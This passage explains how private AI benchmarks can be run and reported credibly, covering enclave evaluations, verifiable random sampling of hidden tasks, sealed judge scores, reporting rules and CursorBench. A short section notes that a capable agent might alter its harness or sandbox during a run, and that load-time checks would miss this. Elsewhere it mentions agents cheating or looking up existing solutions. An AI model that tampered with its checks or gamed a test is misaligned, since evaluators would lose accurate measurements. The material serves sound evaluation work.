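In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google Cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 processor. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined, whose PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals,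 reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts.

A 2024 trial had used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of test data. The pilot went well beyond that by showing that two organizations would put valuable secrets into the same enclave. The paper demonstrates the procedure, but Trask and colleagues report no scores, so readers can't tell how the model did. AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff judged them, so readers would also have to trust AVERI's grading.

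The pilot also fell short of the full design in three ways. Google's model-serving software included proprietary parts that the team could not fully inspect or restrict to approved functions, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

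That last point matters because Google also owned the model and the cloud. The method normally protects an evaluator from a model's owner by relying on a separate cloud provider and chip maker. In this pilot, the evaluator had to trust Google in several roles. Testing the same model on another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the report, would provide stronger evidence that nobody at Google could see the prompts.

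An enclave alone also cannot show that the weights belong to the model customers use. The machine could fingerprint the weights, but someone would still have to match that fingerprint to the public product. The dispute over o3 shows why this matters, since its announced and released versions seem to have used different amounts of computing.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort, and they put the computing overhead at less than 5%. Larger models will need enclaves that span many machines, which the pilot did not attempt.

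#### What an agent benchmark would add

The pilot tested a model with prompts, not an agent that acts through tools. To run the 200 office tasks, the enclave would also have to contain the harness, workspace and office software, and both parties would have to check all of them. *CFAgentBench*, with its 35 mock applications, would need far more checking than a list of prompts.

Tools create a harder problem. The list of approved functions works because the parties submit their code before the test, but an agent writes new commands during the test, so nobody can approve them in advance. The enclave would have to run these commands in a sandbox with no outside connection and reset the sandbox after each task.

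Live network services could reveal the tasks. An agent that searches the web usually puts part of its task into the query, and the search engine might belong to the model's owner. The evaluator could serve saved responses instead, but that would rule out tasks that need current information. Some agents also depend on their developers' own online services, which would have to move inside the enclave.

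If another model plays a customer or judges the work, it needs to be inside as well, or its provider would see the tasks. Using a commercial judge would mean persuading a third company to upload its weights. An openly available judge is simpler. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) lets organizations that test agents on confidential security data host such judges themselves, so the data stay on their own systems. The benchmark keeps these private results out of its public comparisons.

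The two parties would also have to decide how much of the run records to release. Releasing only total scores protects everyone's secrets, but outsiders cannot check for shortcuts or grading errors. Releasing full logs would expose the tasks and perhaps the developer's harness. As a compromise, they could release pass-or-fail results under anonymous task numbers and let the evaluator run a log-checking program inside the enclave.

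Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help contain very capable models. If a model tried to change its harness or sandbox, they say, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the process they describe measures software as it loads, so it would not automatically catch later changes. An agent also has to change files to do its work, so the designers would need to keep the harness and grader where it cannot write, and monitor that area during the run.

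Repeated runs add to these requirements. If an agent takes 50 steps per task, five runs of 200 tasks would require 50,000 model calls and 1,000 clean copies of the environment. This seems feasible, but the pilot provides no evidence about how well it would work.

### Checking a random sample of hidden tasks

A double-blind run can produce an accurate score on faulty tasks. To show that its tasks are sound, the company could let outsiders read 20 of the 200, but if it chose the 20 itself, it could leave out the faulty ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol called NoCherry that takes this choice away from the owner. It works as follows:

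1. The company computes a hash of each task, mixed with a secret random number so that outsiders cannot test guesses about its contents. A task can be a whole folder, so the hash could also cover its starting files and grading rules.
2. The company signs the list of 200 hashes and registers it with several independent servers. It can no longer alter a task, because the hash would not match.
3. A *randomness beacon*, a public network that issues an unpredictable number every three seconds, then produces the number that selects 20 tasks. No single party controls that number.
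4. The company reveals the 20 selected tasks, and anyone can check them against the registered hashes. If the company withholds one, the audit fails.

Servers could use different random numbers if the list reaches some of them slightly later than others. To prevent this, the company's signed list specifies which number to use, and a server must reject any list that arrives too late. In 630 trials with three servers on a local test system, servers that accepted the same list always used the same number.

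#### How likely the sample is to include a faulty task

If k of n tasks are faulty and the protocol selects m, the probability of selecting at least one faulty task is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no faulty task. With ten faulty tasks among 200 and a sample of 20, P is about 0.66, so the company has a 34% chance of avoiding detection. With only one faulty task, P is 0.10. If 42% of the tasks were faulty, as in FrontierMath, the sample would almost certainly include several.

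A clean sample therefore gives limited reassurance. If all 20 sampled tasks were sound, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than 27 of the 200 tasks were faulty, but they could not rule out ten faulty tasks at that confidence level.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every faulty task they see. If they spotted each one only half the time, the chance of finding a fault would drop from 66% to about 40% in the example. The early FrontierMath reviews suggest this limitation is serious. The company also gives up a tenth of its secret tasks with each audit of this size.

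#### Why the company must not try again

The company could register the same tasks repeatedly, changing the order or the secret numbers each time to get a new sample, and publish only a clean result. If it made g hidden attempts, its chance of getting at least one clean sample would be

1 − P^g

When P is 0.66, five attempts raise the chance of escaping detection from 34% to about 87%. Karamuk and colleagues also show how this weakens deterrence. In a simple model, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least G / (G + R), where G is the gain from cheating and R is the loss from being caught. With these figures, R must be about half of G to deter someone who makes a single attempt, and about seven times G to deter someone who makes five hidden attempts.

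NoCherry prevents this by giving each audit a name that the company and the auditor agree on beforehand. A server accepts only one list under each name, and the auditor requires receipts from a fixed group of servers. If at least one server follows the rules, the company cannot complete two audits under the same name.

The company could still see an unfavorable sample, abandon the audit and blame a server for failing to respond. The excuse would be plausible, because some registrations in the tests did not reach every server in time. The auditor therefore checks the servers for what the company registered instead of relying on the company's account. If any server holds a list under the agreed name, the company has to reveal the sample for that list or fail the audit, so an honest company can fail because of a technical fault. The rule also depends on knowing who the company is, since anyone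 can create new signing keys.

#### What the sample cannot show

The protocol proves that the sample was drawn fairly from the registered list, but not that the company's score came from that list. The company could score agent A on 200 easy or faulty tasks and register 200 better ones. It could also leave faulty tasks off the list. Registering the list before the runs would help only if something connected the runs to the list.

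An enclave could provide that connection by hashing the tasks it runs and releasing the hashes with the score. Readers could then check that the scored tasks were the ones the auditors had sampled. TRUCE, an earlier system that Karamuk and colleagues discuss, combines protected evaluation with audits of hashed test items. But its auditor chooses the random sample, so others cannot verify that the choice was fair.

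NoCherry itself takes little compute. For 100,000 items, preparing the hashes took 200 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking a receipt took at most 239 milliseconds. Nobody has yet reported results from using it on a live benchmark, although the developers plan to use it for a group of institutions that hold private video tests.

### Sealing a judge's scores

A model that judges agents' work might favor developers whose names it recognizes. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose making the judge lock in each score before the system reveals which model wrote the answer. The judge combines its score with a secret number and records a hash of the result on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. After the system reveals the model, the judge submits the original score and secret number, and a program checks that they match the hash.

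Pardasani and Singh had seven models grade three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the answering model's name, to test whether names affect scores. They report large changes on some political questions, including a seven-point rise when one judge was told that an Indian model, Sarvam M, had written the answers. But the samples were small, and they compared many pairs of models. In the combined results for factual and subjective questions, only three of 36 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that names matter, though hiding them is a sensible precaution.

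The protocol can prove that a score did not change after the name was revealed, but not that the grading was blind, because the operator could have privately given the judge the name or the judge model could have recognized the author's style. For the office benchmark, the company would also have to remove developers' names from the agents' files and logs before grading. Sealing the scores would not fix a poor judge, such as the one that graded visual work in *EnterpriseClawBench*.

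## Reporting rules for results that others cannot rerun

Conferences and researchers have written rules for what to publish with a score when outsiders cannot rerun the test, but the rules bind very few of the people who report scores. The strictest apply only to papers submitted to one conference, so a company that announces a score on its own website can ignore them.

### What NeurIPS requires

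NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist for every paper. The conference does not require code, but it asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". A detailed recipe could count as one. The checklist has limited force, because NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

Papers whose main contribution is a benchmark or a dataset face tougher rules. They go to a separate track, which NeurIPS renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. The conference wanted authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limits (NeurIPS, 2026). The company with 200 office tasks, for example, would have to say whether its 62% applies only to those tasks or to office work in general.

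In the track's call for papers, NeurIPS requires code at submission if the main contribution is something other people would run, such as a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment or a data generator. Reviewers must be able to get the code and data without asking the authors, or the organizers can reject the paper without review. Authors may share a dataset through a private link during review, but they must make it public by the deadline for the final version. Otherwise, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings.

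NeurIPS (2026) sets out two exceptions in its answers to authors' questions. Authors may keep a *hold-out set* private to avoid contamination, but they must describe it in the paper, and the public part of the dataset must be the main contribution. Authors may also restrict access to data when this is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical records. The application process must then be quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS forbids using this exception to shield data for other reasons and treats misuse as grounds for rejection without review.

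*CFAgentBench*, which keeps only a minority of its tasks private, seems to fit the first exception. *Argo-Bench* is harder to classify, because reviewers would need to inspect its private graders. *EnterpriseClawBench* fits neither exception. To qualify, its owners would have to let a large section of the public apply to read companies' confidential documents, even if they could argue that protecting those documents benefits the public.

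The rules are less consistent about benchmarks that come without code. The call for papers requires code for a benchmark suite, but the instructions to reviewers only "strongly" encourage it for papers on benchmark design and let authors explain its absence. For evaluation tools, the same instructions set the rule "No code = reject" unless the explanation is convincing. The owner of a closed benchmark might therefore get a paper as far as the reviewers by presenting it as a paper on benchmark design. The reviewers would then have to consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper, which would not be possible.

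Such an owner would do better to submit the method as the main contribution and use the scores only as an illustration. A methodology paper need not include code if reviewers can judge its claims without it. This approach also matches the main contribution to what a recipe can support. However, the call also requires the code and datasets for all accepted papers to be made public, so reviewers could still object to scores from hidden data.

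### ReproEvalCard

Owners who can't meet the NeurIPS rules can still report their settings in a standard form. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a ten-field form for evaluations of multi-step systems, including agents.

Four fields describe the system: its type, the model with its version and settings, the prompts, and the tools with the software they run in. A fifth covers any collection of documents that the system searches. Three more describe the grading: the judge's prompts or criteria, the judge model and how it reaches a decision, and the measures and rules that produce the final score. The last two cover run records and randomness controls (random seeds, sampling methods and the number of runs).

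Pattnayak and Bhatia chose these fields after auditing 55 papers from 2022 to 2025. They report that 75% of the papers gave no randomness controls and 61% gave no run records. Among papers on agents, only 31% included the judge's prompts or criteria. These figures are approximate at best, because some fail the arithmetic check described earlier. For example, 61% is impossible with 55 papers, since 33 papers would be 60% and 34 would be 62%. The researchers may have left out papers where a field did not apply, but they do not give separate totals for each field.

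They also tried to reconstruct the evaluation setups of 20 papers using only the text and appendices, and they count two attempts as successes. The most common obstacles were missing randomness controls, which blocked 80% of the reconstructions, and incomplete prompts and model settings, which each blocked 60%. In the original paper on ReAct agents, for example, they found clearly defined benchmarks but no exact model version, formal description of the tools or random seed.

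Pattnayak and Bhatia count two of the 20 reconstructions as successes, which may be too many. They say a reconstruction succeeds only if the paper fully specifies the model, prompts and settings, among other things, but their own breakdown lists no paper that fully specified any of those three. By that rule, none should have passed. Whether the count is two or zero, the exercise supports their main point that papers seldom contain enough detail.

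The researchers partly completed a card for one paper on a tool-using agent, which brought the gaps together in one place. They did not test the card itself by giving a completed one to another team and checking whether that team could get the same score. Such a test would be worth doing and could follow the method that Kohler and colleagues used on social-science papers.

The card suits closed benchmarks in that it doesn't require anyone to release data or code. The invented company could fill in most of the fields without revealing a task. But the card has no field for where the tasks came from, which tasks or runs the owner excluded, the time and memory limits, or how many versions of the agent the owner tried. Earlier examples show that any of these can change a score by several points. The card is also voluntary, and Pattnayak and Bhatia acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reproducibility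 when outsiders have no access to the model or infrastructure.

### Which errors each rule would expose

The table shows how well each rule would reveal four kinds of error in a reported score.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Missing settings | Selected runs | Faulty grader | False number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors who submit to the conference | Some | Few | Few | Few |
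| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track | Authors who submit to that track | Most, because reviewers can inspect the code | Some, because others can repeat the runs later | Many in the public part | Many in the public part, none in a private hold-out |
| ReproEvalCard | Nobody | Most of those in its ten fields | Some, because authors give the number of runs | Bad instructions to the judge, but not wrong verdicts | None |

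The NeurIPS track does best mainly because it excludes most closed benchmarks, and it offers little to a company that cannot release anything. Even for open benchmarks, NeurIPS asks reviewers to check that the code is accessible and works but does not ask them to reproduce the scores, so a false score could go unnoticed until someone else reran the benchmark.

With ReproEvalCard, readers would learn that the invented company ran each agent once, but they would learn about four earlier runs it had discarded only if the company counted them. If the grader had passed 14 useless outputs, readers could find the mistake only if the instructions printed on the card caused it. The rollout cards described earlier would help more with both problems, but they are voluntary too.

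### What Cursor discloses about CursorBench

Cursor publishes far more about its private coding benchmark, CursorBench, than OpenAI did about Expert-SWE, but outsiders still cannot rerun CursorBench.

#### Tasks

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of Cursor's models, says that the tasks come from coding sessions by the company's engineers. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) cites Cursor researcher Sasha Rush as saying that engineers record the questions they ask a model and the code changes they finally submit, which become the tasks and their answers after some cleaning.

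In one example, an engineer complains that a job reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent must find the cause from the code and the live system's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a separate program that converts the code into another form. The converted code never clears the error from the first attempt, so it reports that error again at the end.

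The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks that Cursor used for comparison. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with seven to ten on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. These figures would help another company write tasks of a similar size.

Some of Cursor's benchmark tasks seem to be more than plain recordings of an engineer's work. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of the Cursor engineer who tests new models, describes a task in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model will object. Cursor may have found such a request in its logs, or it may have written or edited one for the test. Anyone rebuilding the benchmark would need to know how often Cursor writes or edits requests.

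#### Harness, versions and costs

Cursor runs every model in its own harness, on the computing platform it uses to train its models. During training, it fixes the versions of its editor and servers for each evaluation, so the model behaves as it would for customers. Scores combine several passes through the tasks.

Cursor's leaderboard lists each model's effort levels separately, with the average cost, tokens and steps per task. None of the agent papers in the audit described earlier gave such costs. The costs also affect how readers interpret the scores. On CursorBench 4.1, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% at its highest effort level and cost $48.11 per task, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at its second-highest level and cost $6.54.

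Cursor also publishes a log of changes to the benchmark. Version 4.0 introduced longer tasks, and version 4.1 changed some of the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* includes scores from version 4.0, so we can compare three models across versions at the same effort levels.

| Model and effort level | CursorBench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
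| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Grok 4.7's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4.6 points to 7.7. The extra time, the changed tasks and chance could each explain this, and the log isn't detailed enough to tell which did.

Leaving out the benchmark version can seriously mislead readers. Anthropic gives a score of 72.9% for Claude Fable 5 without naming the benchmark version, while a later model, Fable 5.1, scored 51.8% on version 4.0. The lower score is much more likely to be due to harder tasks than to a worse model.

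#### What a completed card would look like

The next table sets Cursor's disclosures against ReproEvalCard's ten fields.

| Field | What Cursor discloses | What the leaderboard and the main text of the technical report leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Coding agents in Cursor's harness | Nothing important |
| Model | Name and effort level | Exact version and run dates |
| Prompts | Two example tasks and typical lengths | The harness's instructions and the other tasks |
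| Tools and environment | The kinds of tool and the computing platform | Software versions and the time limit |
| Search setup | Search tools for code and the web | Settings, and any limits on web access during tests |
| Judging criteria | General aims, such as correctness and code quality | The graders' instructions |
| Judge | Graders that are themselves agents | The models behind them |
| Run records | Average cost, tokens and steps | The records |
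| Scoring protocol | Accuracy over all tasks | The number of tasks, any partial credit and the treatment of crashes |
| Randomness | Several passes, and a warning that small differences may be chance | The number of passes and the margins of error |

The number of tasks is the most useful missing item and one of the easiest to supply. Without it, readers cannot apply the arithmetic check or calculate a margin of error. The top score on version 4.1, for example, is 65.4%. With 200 tasks and one run of each, its margin of error would be 6.6 points, enough to include the next five scores. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 2.9 points, enough to include only the next one.

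Evaluators can keep tasks private and still disclose how they ran and scored them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, does this in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. One part of the index, FrontierCode, uses 132 unreleased tasks that belong to Cognition, the maker of a rival coding agent. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each (three), the judge model and the rule for partial credit. It gives zero to attempts that crash or run out of time, and it checks whether agents looked up the existing solution. It also runs the test itself, so readers do not have to rely on Cognition for the scores.

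### A leak from a private benchmark

The Composer 2 report, published in March 2026, describes CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because its tasks come from private sessions. That claim was too confident. Cursor later disclosed, in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that the model's training had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which is the source of many CursorBench tasks.

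Cursor said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench, and it left the benchmark out of the announcement's results. It also removed the data for future models and began a larger update to the benchmark. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, now attaches the disclosure to its Grok 4.5 results. Cursor handled the mistake responsibly, but outsiders learned of the leak only because Cursor told them, and none of the reporting rules above would have revealed it.

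The leak also shows that keeping tasks private works best when their owner does not train models. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, so the company that held the private code was also preparing the training data. An independent owner such as Epoch AI could still leak its tasks when testing a model, but it would have no training set of its own to which it could accidentally add them.

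Training a model to match a benchmark's recipe is a risk even if nothing else leaks. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness that it uses for CursorBench, on tasks meant to resemble its customers' requests. It also tracked CursorBench scores during training. If it used those scores to choose between versions of the model, the final score could be too high, as with any result picked as the best of several. The report does not say whether Cursor used the scores this way.

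### Why Cursor keeps the test private, and what critics object to

Besides citing contamination, Cursor argues that it needs its own test because public benchmarks measure the wrong work. Jain points out that most of them focus on fixing bugs, while developers also ask agents to investigate logs or run long experiments. Public tasks often accept only a narrow set of solutions, or include unnaturally detailed instructions to rule out the others. Real requests are vaguer and may have several acceptable solutions.

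Cursor also wants a test that separates models its customers find very different. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 74.9%, but Cursor found a much wider gap on broader tests.

These are good reasons to write new tasks, but only contamination is a reason to hide them. Cursor could publish vague requests with several acceptable solutions, at least from code it did not mind releasing. Its own code is presumably also confidential, though the company emphasizes contamination more.

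Critics object that one company controls every stage. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, describes the scores as "published by Cursor, run by Cursor", on a test that nobody else has seen. Repeating the scores elsewhere does not make them independent. For example, Epoch AI takes the CursorBench results it lists from Cursor's leaderboard.

Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because its editor supports every major model. This was a reasonable argument when Cursor mainly sold access to other companies' models, but Cursor now competes with those companies. The market research company IDC (2026) reported in September that SpaceX controls both Cursor and Grok. Anthropic also has an interest in whether Cursor is considered neutral, since it was promoting a record score for its own model.

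The leaderboard shows no obvious favoritism. Grok 4.7's best result ranks 22nd of the 53 on version 4.1, behind several models from Google and Anthropic. A company that invented scores would probably have ranked its own model higher. However, a less obvious bias could raise Grok's score by a few points and still leave it in the middle of the table.

The choice of models can also mislead readers. The newest OpenAI model on the leaderboard is GPT-5.6 Sol, although Cursor's Grok 4.7 announcement cites a score for the newer GPT-6 Astra on a different test. The leaderboard therefore does not show that OpenAI's best model trails Google's by 24 points. IDC describes a dispute between OpenAI and Cursor over whether access through Cursor could help train a competing model, and notes that nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. The dispute may explain why GPT-6 Astra is missing, but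 the leaderboard gives no reason.

Cursor investigates results that look too good. When Claude Fable 5 set its record, the team suspected cheating, read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks, and concluded that it had solved problems no other model had. This is the right check, and publishing even a few records from those runs, with confidential details removed, would let others judge the conclusion.

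### How the rankings compare with outside results

Only a few models have scores from both CursorBench and an independent index at matching effort levels. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, gives both scores for three of them. Its independent scores come from an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combined different benchmarks from the current version.

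| Model | CursorBench | Artificial Analysis index | Harness for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 64.8% | 67 | Claude Code |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.3% | 65 | Codex |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 63 | Cursor's command-line program |

The three models rank in the same order on CursorBench and the independent index, but this is weak support for CursorBench. Two random rankings of three models would agree one time in six, and only 1.6 points separate the three CursorBench scores. The harnesses also differ. When Artificial Analysis ran the Claude and GPT models in Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 beat both, although the article does not give their effort levels for those runs. If anything, Cursor's model compared more favorably with the others on the independent index than on CursorBench.

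The choice of effort level matters more here than the choice of benchmark. At their default settings, Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% on CursorBench and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%, both below Composer 2.5. Other effort settings can change that order, so an announcement could truthfully report either one.

The Composer 2 report allows a broader comparison because it lists ten models on CursorBench and two public benchmarks. The comparison is not independent, since Cursor ran most of the tests. The CursorBench ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the Terminal-Bench ranking and 0.87 with the SWE-bench Multilingual ranking, so all three rankings are mostly similar. Composer 2 came second on CursorBench, third on Terminal-Bench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual.

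Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Comparing the two models' scores gives a rough idea of how much more the training helped on Cursor's own test than on other tests.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points |

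Recipe-matching could explain the larger gain on CursorBench. The gain could also be larger because CursorBench measures the work Cursor was trying to improve, or because its tasks left more room for improvement. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to use Cursor's harness. Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup, almost the same as Composer 2's score in Cursor's. Customers who use Composer 2 in Cursor would still benefit from training on the harness, but those who use it elsewhere might not.

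More recent scores are also mixed. In its Grok 4.7 announcement, Cursor compares four models on several benchmarks. They finish in the same order on CursorBench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, with Fable 5.1 first. Fable 5.1 comes third on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but this doesn't contradict CursorBench, because the top three DeepSWE scores are within 2.7 points of each other and the benchmark has only 113 tasks.

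Together, these comparisons suggest that CursorBench can distinguish strong models from weak ones. They do not confirm any particular score, and they cannot establish the ranking of models that are a few points apart.

### Wording for an honest claim

An owner can avoid most misunderstandings by stating separately what it measured, what others can rebuild, and what they have to take on trust. The invented company could publish the statement below. The details about repeated runs and regrading are examples, and the company should include them only if they are true.

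> We ran agent A and agent B once each on our 200 private office tasks in May 2026. A completed 124 tasks (62%) and B completed 110 (55%), a lead of 7 points for A (95% interval 1 to 13). We counted crashes as failures, excluded no tasks and made no other complete runs of either agent. Two staff members regraded 50 outputs without knowing which agent had produced them, and disagreed with our grader on four. We have published how we chose the tasks, the exact version and settings of each agent, the harness, and the grader's instructions. Other organizations can use these to build a similar test from their own documents, but their scores will differ from ours and will not confirm or refute our results. We sell agent A, and nobody outside our company has seen the tasks or repeated the runs. Readers have to trust us that the counts and grades are correct, that we have reported every run, and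 that neither agent was trained on these tasks. These results do not show how often either agent would succeed in another company's office.

The regrading is the only part of the statement that addresses a faulty grader. The interval comes from the paired results, so the company should publish those as well. If it had tried ten versions of agent A before choosing one, it would have to say so in the first paragraph and report a fresh run of the chosen version.

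A journalist or researcher who reports someone else's closed score needs less space, but should make clear who ran the test. For CursorBench, this would be enough:

> Cursor reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 65.4% at extra high effort on CursorBench 4.1, a private test based on coding sessions in Cursor's own product. Cursor chose the tasks, ran the models in its own harness and graded the results. It published the score without the number of tasks or a margin of error. Outsiders cannot rerun the test. Cursor also develops models that compete with those it ranks.
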